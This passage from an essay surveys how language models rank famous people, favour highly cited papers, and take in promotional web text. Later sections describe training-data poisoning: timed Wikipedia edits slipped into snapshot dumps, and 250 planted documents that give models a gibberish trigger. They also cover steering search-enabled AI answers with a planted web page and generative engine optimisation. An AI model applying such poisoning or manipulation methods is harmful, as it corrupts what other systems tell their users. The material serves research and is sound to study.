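A designer might also ask a model to name good people without giving it a list. In *One world, one opinion?*, Goethals and Rhue (2024) came close to this by asking GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 for the greatest, most famous, most influential, most important and most impactful person. They asked in ten languages and also asked about 14 narrower categories, such as poet and political figure.

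Einstein appeared in 74.1 per cent of answers about the greatest or most famous "person", followed by Jesus (70.8 per cent), Newton (57.6) and Muhammad (56.3). Gallup's winner in 2020 got 18 per cent, but the models could give several names at once, which makes high percentages easier to reach. For "political figure", Gandhi came first with 71.2 per cent and Mandela second with 61.9. Mao appeared in 46.3 per cent of the answers and Hitler in 30.3.

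The published totals combine "greatest" with "most famous" and "most influential", so Hitler's place in them is not evidence that the models admired him. It does show that treating these words as interchangeable can confuse fame or influence with admiration. The adjective made little difference to how varied the names were, though "greatest" produced somewhat more names than "most famous".

Language mattered less here than in Buyl's study. Gandhi was the most frequent political figure in most languages, though Mao led in Russian and Chinese, and Mandela in Urdu and Bengali. The answers in the ten languages are therefore not independent of one another, and the models may draw on much the same text about the same few people each time.

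Rankings based on Wikipedia links show what pure prominence looks like. Their usual method is PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages:

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/L(j)

The sum covers every page j that links to page i. L(j) is the number of links on page j, N is the total number of pages, and d is usually 0.85. A page ranks highly if many pages link to it, especially pages that rank highly and have few other links.

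In *Interactions of Cultures and Top People of Wikipedia* (2015), Young-Ho Eom and colleagues ranked people by the links leading to their articles in 24 language editions of Wikipedia. The Swedish botanist Carl Linnaeus came first, ahead of Jesus and Aristotle. Linnaeus named thousands of plants and animals, and articles about them link to his. When the researchers also counted the links leading out of each article, Hitler came first, followed by Michael Jackson and Madonna.

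*Who's Bigger?* (2013), a book by Steven Skiena and Charles Ward, ranked people by combining links, page views and other measures of their Wikipedia articles. It put Jesus first, Napoleon second, Muhammad third and Hitler seventh. These rankings are sensible as measures of historical prominence. A link to Hitler's article indicates that he is relevant to the subject, but the formula does not measure whether the writer approves of him.

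### Papers that everyone already cites

Citations are a form of academic popularity, and language models seem to reinforce it. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Andres Algaba and colleagues (2024) removed the references from recent machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest replacements. Its suggestions resembled the original references in many ways but favoured highly cited papers more strongly. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for a paper's age, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same bias.

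In a larger study the following year, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, the group collected almost 275,000 references that GPT-4o generated for 10,000 papers from many fields. GPT-4o again favoured highly cited work.

Memory may partly explain this. Without a search tool, a model can correctly name only papers it has learned about, and its training text mentions famous papers far more often. When it tries to name an obscure one, it may invent a reference, which cannot count as a citation of an obscure paper. A system that searches a library catalogue might do better, or it might favour popular papers because the catalogue ranks them higher.

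Bias in a model's suggestions could reinforce itself. If scientists cite the papers a model suggests, the next model trains on text that mentions those papers even more. The same could happen with moral exemplars if teachers or journalists ask models for examples of inspiring people. These studies measured the bias in the suggestions, but not how often people follow them.

### Promotional text in the training data

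The companies that build language models collect text from the same web that Epstein's staff filled with flattering pages. Taking an article down does not delete the copies others have already made, so the Forbes article about Epstein could still be in a training set.

An edit to Wikipedia might end up in a language model's training data even if volunteers reverse it within minutes. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that many developers train on complete copies of Wikipedia, which the site makes on a predictable schedule. Someone who changes an article just before the copying program reaches it can get the change into the copy before an editor undoes it. The team estimated that an attacker could tamper with 6.5 per cent of articles this way if nobody took further precautions. They did not try the method on the real Wikipedia.

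Controlled experiments show that documents planted in training data can change what a model says. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 such documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Anthropic has also improved model behavior by training on stories about well-behaved AI systems. But a paid profile contains no trigger phrase, and the training data may also include court reports and news stories about the same person, so adding the profile may not change what a model says about them.

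No controlled study appears to have measured whether promotional articles in training data make a model describe someone more favorably, but one is feasible. A researcher could invent a businessman with a mixed record, add fifty flattering profiles of him to one copy of the training text and none to another, train a small model on each, and compare how they describe him. A simpler check would be to count how often a sentence from the Forbes article appears in the openly published OLMo data, with the index that Mozafari and colleagues used to count names. This would show whether the article was in the training data, but not whether it affected the model.

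### Promotional text found by live search

Many AI systems now search the web before they answer, so a new page can influence them within days, without retraining. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed this by publishing an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself at the top. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating it. He had chosen a subject on which no other page could contradict him. It would presumably be harder to mislead AI systems this way about a convicted financier, but it might be easy with a local benefactor whom no newspaper has investigated.

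In a controlled study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models web pages that disagreed about controversial questions. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that matter to human readers, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. A press release is usually very relevant to a question about its subject, and a model that gives little weight to tone may not discount it for excessive praise.

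In *GEO* (2024), short for "generative engine optimization", Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues tested how website owners could take advantage of such systems. They rewrote web pages and measured how prominently AI-generated answers used them. Adding quotations, statistics and citations raised a page's visibility by up to 40 per cent. Most of the questions had nothing to do with anyone's character, and the study did not measure whether readers came away with a better opinion of a page's subject.

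Reputation firms now sell this kind of optimisation to people and companies. Their success stories are weak evidence because they rarely include a comparison with similar people or companies that did not pay. In a fair trial, researchers would recruit little-known volunteers, publish accurate but flattering profiles of a randomly chosen half, and ask several AI systems about all of them before and afterwards. They would ask each question both with and without web search. A change that appeared only with search on would come from the new pages, and might vanish as soon as somebody took them down.
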